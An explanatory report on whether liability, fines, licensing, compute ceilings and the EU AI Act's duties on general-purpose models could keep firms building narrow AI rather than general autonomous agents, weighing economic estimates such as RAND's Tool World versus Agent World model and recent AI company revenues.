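# Regulatory levers that could sustain a narrow-AI equilibrium

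## What a narrow-AI equilibrium is and when a rule could hold it

A narrow-AI equilibrium is a lasting state in which firms build and sell AI for bounded tasks, such as reading medical scans or forecasting the weather, because general agents that act on their own are unprofitable or illegal. The AI industry is not in that state now. Its leading firms sell systems that write software and operate a computer for the user, and they compete to make them more capable.

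The idea comes from a dispute over how independent AI should be. One camp wants AI to remain a tool under human direction. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that people could forgo general agents and "lose surprisingly little". The independent researcher Gwern holds that agents outperform tools across many tasks, which would make restraint hard to sustain. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes both positions and estimates that staying with tools would mean much less economic growth.

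Regulatory levers are legal rules that change what a firm gains or loses by building one kind of AI rather than another. Some already exist, such as the European Union's duties on makers of general models and the American approval system for medical algorithms. Others are proposals, including limits on computing power and liability for harm regardless of fault. Whether any of them could keep firms to narrow AI depends on how much a firm would lose under the rule compared with what it would gain from a general agent.

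### Narrow, general, autonomous

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a bank's credit-scoring program. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a system. They collect examples with known answers (for credit scoring, past borrowers and whether each one repaid) and train the system to reproduce the answers, hoping it will also be right about new cases. Because the task is fixed, they can hold back some of the examples from training and count the system's errors on them.

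A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently and fit into many products. One example is the model behind a chatbot that translates a letter, explains a tax form and repairs a spreadsheet formula. Its developers train it to fill in words hidden from a vast body of text rather than for any of those jobs, and its broad abilities result from that training. The term is also a legal category in the EU's AI Act. As the European Commission explains it, the category covers a model that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker sells it. Recital 99 of the Act gives large generative models as the typical example.

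An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. For example, when a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon, the agent searches flights, compares hotels and pays. A general agent can take on tasks across many fields. Scholars define "agent" in very different ways. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which would seem to include a thermostat. Under one from 2023, an agent must make steady progress towards goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

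Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. In cars, it ranges from cruise control, which only holds the speed, to robotaxis, which drive with nobody at the wheel. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of 21 scholarly works, traces a different meaning to Russell and Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning. A fixed program that trades shares all day unsupervised is autonomous in the approval sense but barely so in the learning sense, so a statute that didn't define the word could cover the program or miss it. The approval sense is more useful for questions of human control because it tracks whether a person can stop an action before it happens.

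Generality and autonomy vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each from 0 to 5 and score four systems, most of them now several generations old:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot with tools | 3 | 3 |

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, since it handles traffic on its own and can do nothing else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes such cars from its scope because they are narrow. A chatbot without tools can answer questions on almost anything, so it is general, but it is passive because it responds only when prompted. A rule aimed only at autonomy would burden the car and not the chatbot, and a rule aimed only at generality would do the reverse.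 Aguirre adds intelligence as a third property and would forbid only systems that combine all three to a high degree.

The last two rows of the table suggest that it would be hard to allow general models while keeping agents out. Both chatbots get the same grade for generality, but the newer one is a grade higher in autonomy because its makers improved its reasoning and gave it tools such as control of a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a single underlying model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and setting around it. A firm that may lawfully sell a passive general model, and the customers who buy it, therefore already have much of what they need to build an agent.

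### Why the state would need support

An equilibrium here is a state that no party gains by leaving on its own. Driving on the right is an example. A driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps to the right risks a collision, so the custom needs little policing.

Narrow AI lacks that property. If every firm sells only narrow products, the first to launch a general agent has that market to itself, so the reward for launching one may be highest when all the other firms hold back. Governments are in a similar position towards one another. For the equilibrium to last, leaving it has to be unprofitable, and the law can make it so for firms by imposing costs on those that leave.

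### The firm's test

Let D be the extra profit per year that a firm would make from a general agent over a narrow product, before any legal burden. The firm stays narrow when

K + pF + L + M ≥ D

where

- K is the extra cost of complying with the law, in tests, paperwork, staff and delay;
- p is the chance that an authority catches and punishes a breach, and F is the penalty;
- L is the extra damages the firm expects to pay to people its agent harms;
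- M is the profit it loses from markets that are closed to the agent.

The term pF comes from the economics of crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) writes that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. He also quotes the economist Gary Becker's fuller formula for the expected value of an offence, pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain, f is the fine and U is the worth the offender attaches to money. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to Y − pf, so a breach is profitable whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine. A firm that fears ruin will weigh a very large fine more heavily than pF suggests.

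In an invented example, a software company earns $40 million a year from a program that sorts insurance claims. It could instead earn $100 million by selling a general agent that runs a client's whole back office, so D is $60 million. Compliance would cost an extra $12 million. The company estimates a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, an expected cost of $10 million. It also expects $15 million in extra damages and would lose $8 million from a country that bars such agents. These costs total $45 million, which is less than D, so the company builds the agent.

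Regulators could close the $15 million gap by raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 25 percent, or by raising the penalty from $100 million to $250 million. Either change raises the expected penalty from $10 million to $25 million. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, argue that the two are not equivalent, because research on deterrence finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Spending on detection may therefore do more than a larger penalty. That research is about crime in general, and it is less clear how well it applies to a company with a legal department. They also warn that a firm may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, a concern that does not depend on the deterrence research.

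If better technology raises the agent's earnings to $150 million, D becomes $110 million, and the strengthened rules, worth $60 million, fall $50 million short even though nobody has repealed any of them. Stigler's remedy for offences in general is to make expected penalties rise with expected gains. A fine set as a share of revenue partly does this, unlike a fixed fine.

The test is harder to pass than the arithmetic suggests. Every term on the left counts only the *extra* burden on the agent, so a rule that burdens both kinds of product equally adds nothing. K can even be negative if regulators enforce duties on the narrow product that they cannot apply to the general one, in which case the law pushes firms toward the general product. Wang and colleagues point out that policymakers designed much of their toolkit for task-specific systems in fields like hiring and credit. One New Mexico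 bill would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit scorer but very little for a general model.

L tends to be less than the real harm because the injured party may never sue and the firm may be unable to pay in full (Shavell 1984, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*). A start-up with $5 million in assets loses at most $5 million, whatever a court awards, and the same limit weakens the effect of F.

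The test also has to hold for every firm able to build a general agent, including the one with the strongest incentive to build it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that when entry is easy, rules that bind only established companies may shift the activity to less scrupulous ones. A rule that falls short can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between the maker of a general model and a specialist who adapts it to one field. In that game, the maker can prefer to meet only the legal minimum, even when that minimum is below the level of safety it would have chosen without a rule. The game is stylised, but the result gives a reason to doubt that some regulation is always better than none.

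### The government's test

A government keeps a restriction when the harm avoided seems to outweigh the national gain given up, given what rival countries do. That gain is large if Sytsma's model is roughly right. Benefits outside the model, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to justify forgoing agents until 2045.

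That loss is large, but Sytsma's model assumes that agents turn out safe, so the figure has to be weighed against the harm that restraint would avoid. Someone who valued the harm from a catastrophe at fifty years of national output (an invented figure again) would accept the loss if restraint lowered the catastrophe's probability by between 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Whether people find a reduction of that size believable will depend on how seriously they take the danger. Aguirre also thinks the gain is mostly postponed, because a society that waits until general agents are safe can still collect the rewards later.

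Rival countries affect both sides of the comparison. If another power builds general agents, a country that abstains gives up commercial and military standing as well as income. Abstaining also prevents less harm, because foreign agents could still attack the country's computer networks. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a likely response, in which policymakers worried about China favour a few "national champions" able to match foreign competitors. Aguirre rejects the premise, arguing that a race between the United States and China would settle only "which nation superintelligence gets first". A government persuaded of that has less reason to fear being left behind, but it still has to worry about the harm its rival's agents might do.

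A rule has to pass both tests, because the firm's test determines what companies build and the government's test determines whether the rule survives. If a law passes only the government's test, it remains popular and in force, but companies ship agents and pay the fines. If it passes only the firm's test, companies obey, but the legislature repeals the law as rival countries grow richer. The tests are linked because the profits that tempt firms are part of the national gain. When D rises, the rule must be stricter to keep firms narrow, and it also costs the country more.

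### Prices, permissions and ceilings

Some levers make a general agent more expensive but leave the choice to the firm. Liability raises L, and fines raise pF through either a larger penalty or better detection. A firm with a safe and very valuable agent can still go ahead and pay, which is the attraction of these levers but also their weakness if the aim is an equilibrium.

Others require a firm to obtain an approval or a licence before it sells, which raises K through testing and delay, and raises M for as long as approval is refused. A firm that sells without permission also faces pF. Curl and Rozenshtein think this kind of prevention is most valuable when harm is hard to reverse. They see overbreadth as its main risk, because regulators have to predict the harms of a technology with countless uses. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) bases the choice between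 liability and direct regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. For general agents, the first factor favours liability, because developers usually know more than officials, but the second favours permission, because damages from the worst accidents could exceed any company's assets. Shavell's 1984 model suggests that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

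A ceiling forbids anything above a set amount, such as a quantity of computing power used in training. For a law-abiding firm, it reduces D to whatever the best system under the ceiling can earn. It doesn't change D for a firm prepared to cheat, so deterrence depends entirely on pF. A ceiling also needs something to measure. Wang and colleagues object that the features shared by all uses of a general model tend to be technical, such as its size or the computation behind it, and that these are often poor proxies for the harm a regulator has in mind.

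Economists have a standard way of choosing between a price and a ceiling. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the two are equivalent under perfect knowledge, since for any quantity there is a price that produces it. When knowledge is imperfect, they differ in what they leave uncertain. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) explains that a pollution tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would be the efficient way to hire them, but the rescue would fail if too few turned up.

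Firms can only guess at D for general agents, and regulators know even less. An authority that relies on fines or damages may set them too low and find out only when the agents are already on sale. A ceiling does not require a correct guess about D, provided that the authority can detect violations. If D is enormous, however, the country is also giving up an enormous amount of income, and the pressure moves from the firm's test to the government's.

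## What general agents earn over narrow systems

General agents could enrich both the country that uses them and the firms that sell them, but by different amounts. If an agent finishes a month's work in a day, the customer keeps much of the saving, and keeps more if competing sellers cut their prices. National output could therefore rise a lot while sellers earn little. The national gain matters for the government's test, while the sellers' profit matters for the firm's test.

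No country's economy has yet run on general agents, so economists use models to estimate the national gain. Firms' published accounts show the revenue of the whole business rather than the extra profit from agents, which is the quantity D in the firm's test.

### RAND's two economies

The RAND study by Sytsma follows two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, agents do any job at least as well as a human, and firms can add more agents by buying more computers. Both scenarios are deliberately extreme, meant to bound what might happen.

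Output in each world depends on physical capital, workers and technology. In Tool World the formula is

Output = C^0.35 × (T × W)^0.65

where C is the stock of buildings and machines, T is the level of technology and W is the number of human workers. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

Output = C^0.35 × (T × (W + eN))^0.65

Here N is the number of agents and e is the number of people whose work each agent does, somewhere between 1 and 10. If a country with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents that each do the work of two people, its effective workforce doubles and output rises by about 57 percent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), even without new factories or ideas.

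The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. Each year the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level. From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware can also support more agents as prices fall, which represents agents helping to make more agents. Growth then reinforces itself, because agents raise output, some of that output buys hardware, and the hardware runs more agents. The human workforce can't expand this way, and grows by 0.7 percent a year at the start and 0.5 percent at the end.

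Technology improves through research, and AI contributes to research differently in each world. With H human researchers, total research effort in Tool World is (1 + t)H, where t is between 0.1 and 0.9, so AI tools make ten researchers as productive as nineteen at most. In Agent World, the effort is H + aJ, where J is the number of agents doing research and a is the number of human researchers each agent is worth, between 1 and 20. Ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate based on past experience.

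Many of these values are guesses. Sytsma labels several of the ranges for agents "highly speculative" and others "pure speculation", and handles the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model 1,000 times with random values spread evenly across each range. Every run starts both worlds from the same position in 2025 and compares them twenty years later. The spread of results shows how much the answer depends on the guesses, but not how likely each future is, since nobody knows how likely the values are.

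### How large the gap is

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045, its GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, although Sytsma elsewhere rounds this to "three times" and "nearly four times".

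The gap is much smaller in a typical run, where an economy that grows at 4.6 percent for twenty years ends up about 1.65 times the size of one that grows at 2.0 percent. Even at the mean rate of 5.8 percent, the ratio is only about 2.1. The figure of 3.6 is higher because it averages final sizes, and in a few runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. A single run that finished 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average of 1,000 runs. A government should probably use 1.65 to estimate the typical cost of abstaining, and the 3.6 average if it worries about missing an economic explosion.

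Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. Judging from the equations, another reason is that human researchers in Agent World don't get the bonus t that AI tools give them in Tool World. A real country with agents could keep using tools too, so these runs are weak evidence that restricting agents could raise growth.

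The result depends most on how much hardware each agent needs, and the assumed range for this spans a factor of 1,000. It also depends heavily on the share of output that goes into hardware and on the agents' research ability.

Sytsma also reports a threshold in the share of researchers who are agents. Below a quarter, growth barely improves. At 90 percent or more, Agent World's lead by 2045 exceeds 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year, as different passages of the study give different figures. If that is right, a rule that allowed agents in offices but kept most research in human hands would give up most of the gain. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, though, because the cheap hardware that fills laboratories with agents also fills workplaces with them, and the extra growth may come from the workplaces.

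### How far to trust the estimate

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising", because the model by definition ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to human population growth. It is more revealing that Tool World, after twenty years of AI tools, is only 3 percent richer than a world without AI.

The gain is that small because tools in the model raise output only by speeding up research. A nurse who uses one to write notes in half the time and sees more patients adds nothing to Tool World's GDP. Tool World also has no AI that works by itself, however narrow, so its workforce consists only of people. A narrow-AI equilibrium could allow robotaxis, which replace drivers without being general agents. Keeping AI narrow should therefore reduce output by less than the gap between the two worlds. How much less depends on how many jobs narrow automation could reach, which the study doesn't estimate.

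Other assumptions favour Agent World. One is that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, so the agents are safe. Another is that displaced workers move straight into other useful activity. A third is that agents can replace people completely in any task, whereas studies of existing AI tend to find that it works best alongside people. If some steps still need people, the number of people still limits growth.

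Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) includes part of what is missing, because displaced workers in its model have to search for jobs in other occupations. The model covers 2026 to 2030, and in the mildest of its three scenarios AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. This period is shorter than RAND's, so a direct comparison of the figures would be unfair, but the result suggests that the gains could be slow to arrive. Sytsma's *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025) similarly points out that electricity and the internet both took time to affect the economy fully.

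Economists disagree widely about the size of the effect. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. RAND's 3.8 points is one estimate in that range.

### The price of abstaining and the price of waiting

Sytsma calculates that forgoing agents would need to bring benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to be justified. The calculation discounts future output by 8 percent a year and finds the certain sum a planner would accept in place of the 1,000 uncertain outcomes. The figure is 2.8 for a planner who hardly minds risk and falls to 1.2 for a very cautious one, who gives little weight to the rare outcomes with explosive growth.

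These are one-off totals for the whole period, and Sytsma considers them "relatively modest" beside the possible loss of human control. They rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth gap continues after 2045. For the person in the earlier example, who valued a catastrophe at fifty years of national output, restraint would then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.8 to 15.4 percentage points to break even.

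Delay also has an economic cost, which matters for Aguirre's argument that restraint mostly postpones the gain. In the model's median run, bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of annual GDP, or 5 percent per month. Sytsma concludes that a delay of about two years would cost as much as the cautious planner's whole allowance for safety.

That conclusion looks too strong, since a two-year delay can hardly cost as much as two decades without agents. The calculation shifts the whole growth path by a year, so it includes growth that would have happened anyway. The same measure would give a value of roughly 20 percent of GDP for an economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent. Delay is still expensive if agents are as productive as in the model, but the monthly figure overstates their contribution.

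### What the accounts of AI companies show

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which links the recovery to new models, price cuts and agents that automate work. The company's operating loss was larger than its revenue, at about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Its annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

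Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now earns more, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*). By the end of October 2026, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to a company filing with the US stock-market regulator, as reported by EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

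Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the accounting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter, which leaves out certain costs. A headline on the site of 24/7 Wall St., which also published *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), reports an operating loss of $567 million. On present earnings, D could therefore be small or even negative for both companies.

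Investors expect that to change. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when its shares start trading, according to The Straits Times. If shareholders wanted an illustrative 5 percent return a year, Anthropic would need profits averaging $70 billion a year indefinitely to justify that value. Some of this would come from products that aren't agents, so $70 billion is a rough ceiling on the D that investors expect for Anthropic. A regulator would still find it hard to offset a sum that large with fines and paperwork.

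Existing contracts make it harder for companies to retreat from general AI. Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, EconoTimes reported. A company that had to fall back on narrow products would probably struggle to use that much capacity, and would still owe much of the money unless its suppliers released it from the contracts. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the business will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve self-improving AI development. A firm that believes this would expect to lose existing customers if it held back.

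### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Neither company publishes a current figure. The best clue is from February 2026, when annualized sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total annualized sales were then $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code's share was about 18 percent. The share for all agents must have been higher, because many customers build their own on Anthropic's models.

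It is also becoming harder to measure what general agents earn over narrow systems. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, so that users can move from a simple question to a multi-step task in one conversation (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the company can't easily separate chatbot revenue from agent revenue, a legislator will have trouble distinguishing the two kinds of product.

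Consumers have taken up personal agents quickly, but it is unclear how much money the agents bring in. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent within a month and a half. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival product, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Ten million people paying that price would bring in $2.4 billion a year, about 3 percent of Anthropic's present sales, and for now businesses are the larger market.

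### What agents are worth to a customer

A business will pay for an agent only if its work is good enough to use. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

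An agent with a success rate of 41.3 percent still fails on most projects, but it can save a client money. Suppose a freelancer would charge $600 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking the result costs $100, and the client hires the freelancer if the work is no good. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average cost is $705, so trying the agent wastes money. At 21 percent it is $594, almost the same as going straight to the freelancer, and at 41.3 percent it is about $472. With these invented prices, trying the agent first went from losing money to saving 21 percent in thirteen months. A regulator who had measured D in October 2025 would have found very little to offset.

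Software offers a larger example. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with AI, backed by a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

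If that team had eight people who each cost $250,000 a year, the old method would have cost $2 million to $4 million. Even after spending several hundred thousand dollars on the people involved, the customer would save well over $1 million, while the AI supplier would receive only $120,000, out of which it has to pay for computing. However, the engineer estimated the time saved himself or herself, and GitHub has a reason to publicise a success because it sells coding agents.

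Because the customer gets most of the gain here, a modest fine or tax might not stop the sale even if it exceeded the supplier's profit on the project. The supplier could raise its price several times over and the customer would still gain. A legal cost that the supplier can pass on stops the sale only if it exceeds the combined gain of buyer and seller.

### Drexler, Gwern and the case for specialists

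The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not take the form of a general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many different systems would do different tasks, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some services would develop new ones on request, so the whole collection could be as flexible as a general intelligence without any single system pursuing its own goals. Separate systems could also speed up AI research by automating one research task after another. Agents would be one product among many, but Drexler still took worries about them seriously, writing in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

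If narrow systems beat general agents on cost and quality, D is small and little regulation is needed to sustain a narrow-AI equilibrium. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents have the advantage.

Part of that argument is about speed. When one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law). If a person's approval currently takes a fraction h of the total time, improving the AI can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a stock trader's approval takes half the time, better software can at most double the speed. A firm therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves. Gwern notes that in chess, teams of humans and computers eventually began losing because of the humans' mistakes.

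Gwern also argues that being able to act can make an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to keep working on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

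Both parts of Gwern's argument support autonomy more than generality, since a trading algorithm and AlphaGo are autonomous but narrow. A narrow-AI equilibrium could permit such systems, which would preserve much of the advantage Gwern describes. The argument is a stronger objection to rules that require a person to approve every decision than to limits on generality.

### How foundation models changed the argument

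The strongest economic case for generality came later, with foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a narrow system costs $2 million per task, mostly for collecting examples, while a general model costs $1 billion to train and $50,000 to adapt to each task. The general model is cheaper overall once it serves about 513 tasks. Once someone has trained it, a newcomer to any one market can adapt it for $50,000 instead of spending $2 million on a narrow system. Savings of this kind weaken Drexler's case wherever an adapted general model does the job well enough.

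Foundation models also complicate Gwern's account, because training on text prediction is how one would make a tool, though these tools proved easy to turn into agents. Gwern remarks that GPT-3, an early language model trained only on prediction, could already imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that labs now make their systems more agentic because "it makes business sense".

Drexler was partly right about the products. Anthropic sells one agent for programming, another for office work, and a platform on which customers build their own, and each does particular jobs on request. But the products share the same underlying models, so a firm that loses the right to sell one product still has the models and can put them into another for little money.

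### Where specialised systems still win

General agents have little to add in the weather forecasting market. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a specialised AI system alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. The Centre reported improvements of up to 20 percent on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. A general agent can use the forecast to make plans, but its owner would gain nothing by having it calculate the forecast again. Similarly, Waymo's passengers pay for a safe journey, and the ability to do unrelated tasks, such as drafting contracts, would not make the car better at providing one.

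The evidence from office work is more ambiguous. Users of Anthropic's business service who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's report on the company's filing. General agents evidently don't yet account for most of what companies spend on office work, and specialised accounting or payroll programs may be good enough for many companies. But Claude Cowork only appeared in January 2026, so spending could equally be low because it is at an early stage of growth.

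Specialists seem to do best where the task stays the same, good examples are plentiful, and errors are easy to measure and expensive to make. Firms in such markets may stay narrow with little legal intervention. Software is harder to keep narrow, because each project is different and customers already spend heavily on agents. A legal lever has to outweigh D in software too, since a company that builds a general agent for programmers can adapt it for accountants at little extra cost.

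## The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models duties that makers of narrow models do not have. This puts a legal burden on generality, which in principle is what the firm's test requires, but the burden is small, and a firm that complies may keep building general agents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine firms that breach them.

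### How a model comes under the Act

The definition in Article 3(63) turns on significant generality, the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Officials can't measure that directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that is easier to apply. As the law firm commentary Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains it, a model meets the test if

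- its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. A computer that performs a million billion of these a second would need about three years to reach 10^23. According to the European Commission, developers use roughly 10^23 FLOPs to train a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset. An earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower.

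The test is only indicative. A model that meets it but handles only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening low-resolution images, is not a general-purpose model, while a model that doesn't meet it can still be one if it is versatile enough. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering the model through an app, a download or an API counts as placing it on the market, as does using it internally in a way that is essential to a service for others.

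A second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, identifies models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or public safety. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission agrees, the additional duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

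### A transcription model and a chat model

Two hypothetical models illustrate the steps. One transcribes court hearings. The other is a chat model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the chat model.

| Step | Court transcription model | General chat model |
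|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Above 10^23? | Yes | Yes |
| Generates language? | Yes, transcripts | Yes |
| Wide range of tasks? | No | Yes |
| General-purpose model? | No | Yes |
| Above 10^25? | No | Yes, so presumed to carry systemic risk |

The transcription model meets both parts of the indicative test but still doesn't count as a general-purpose model, because it can do only one thing. A weather model would fail the test itself, since it produces neither language nor pictures from text.

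The duties depend on the model's range rather than the product's. If the court service had bought a transcription program built on the chat model, the program would be just as narrow, but the chat model would still be a general-purpose model and its developer would still have every duty. The exemption therefore benefits companies that train a narrow model from scratch, which is often the expensive way to make a narrow product now that general models are cheap to adapt.

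The company that adapts the chat model has few duties, because it becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary adaptation uses far less, and connecting a model to a web browser or a payment system may need no training. A start-up can therefore turn another company's chat model into a general agent without taking on a model provider's duties.

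### The duties at each tier

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing and energy use, and hand it over when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, asks for it;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
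- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free, open-source models do not need the representative or either set of documentation if they make no money from the model and it carries no systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
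- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

These are duties to document, test, report and secure. Neither article limits how many tasks a model may perform or how long it may act without a person's approval.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's articles into detailed steps. Companies may sign it or show compliance another way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Code's safety chapter works. A signatory has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, including as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. It estimates the harm, leaves a safety margin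 for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

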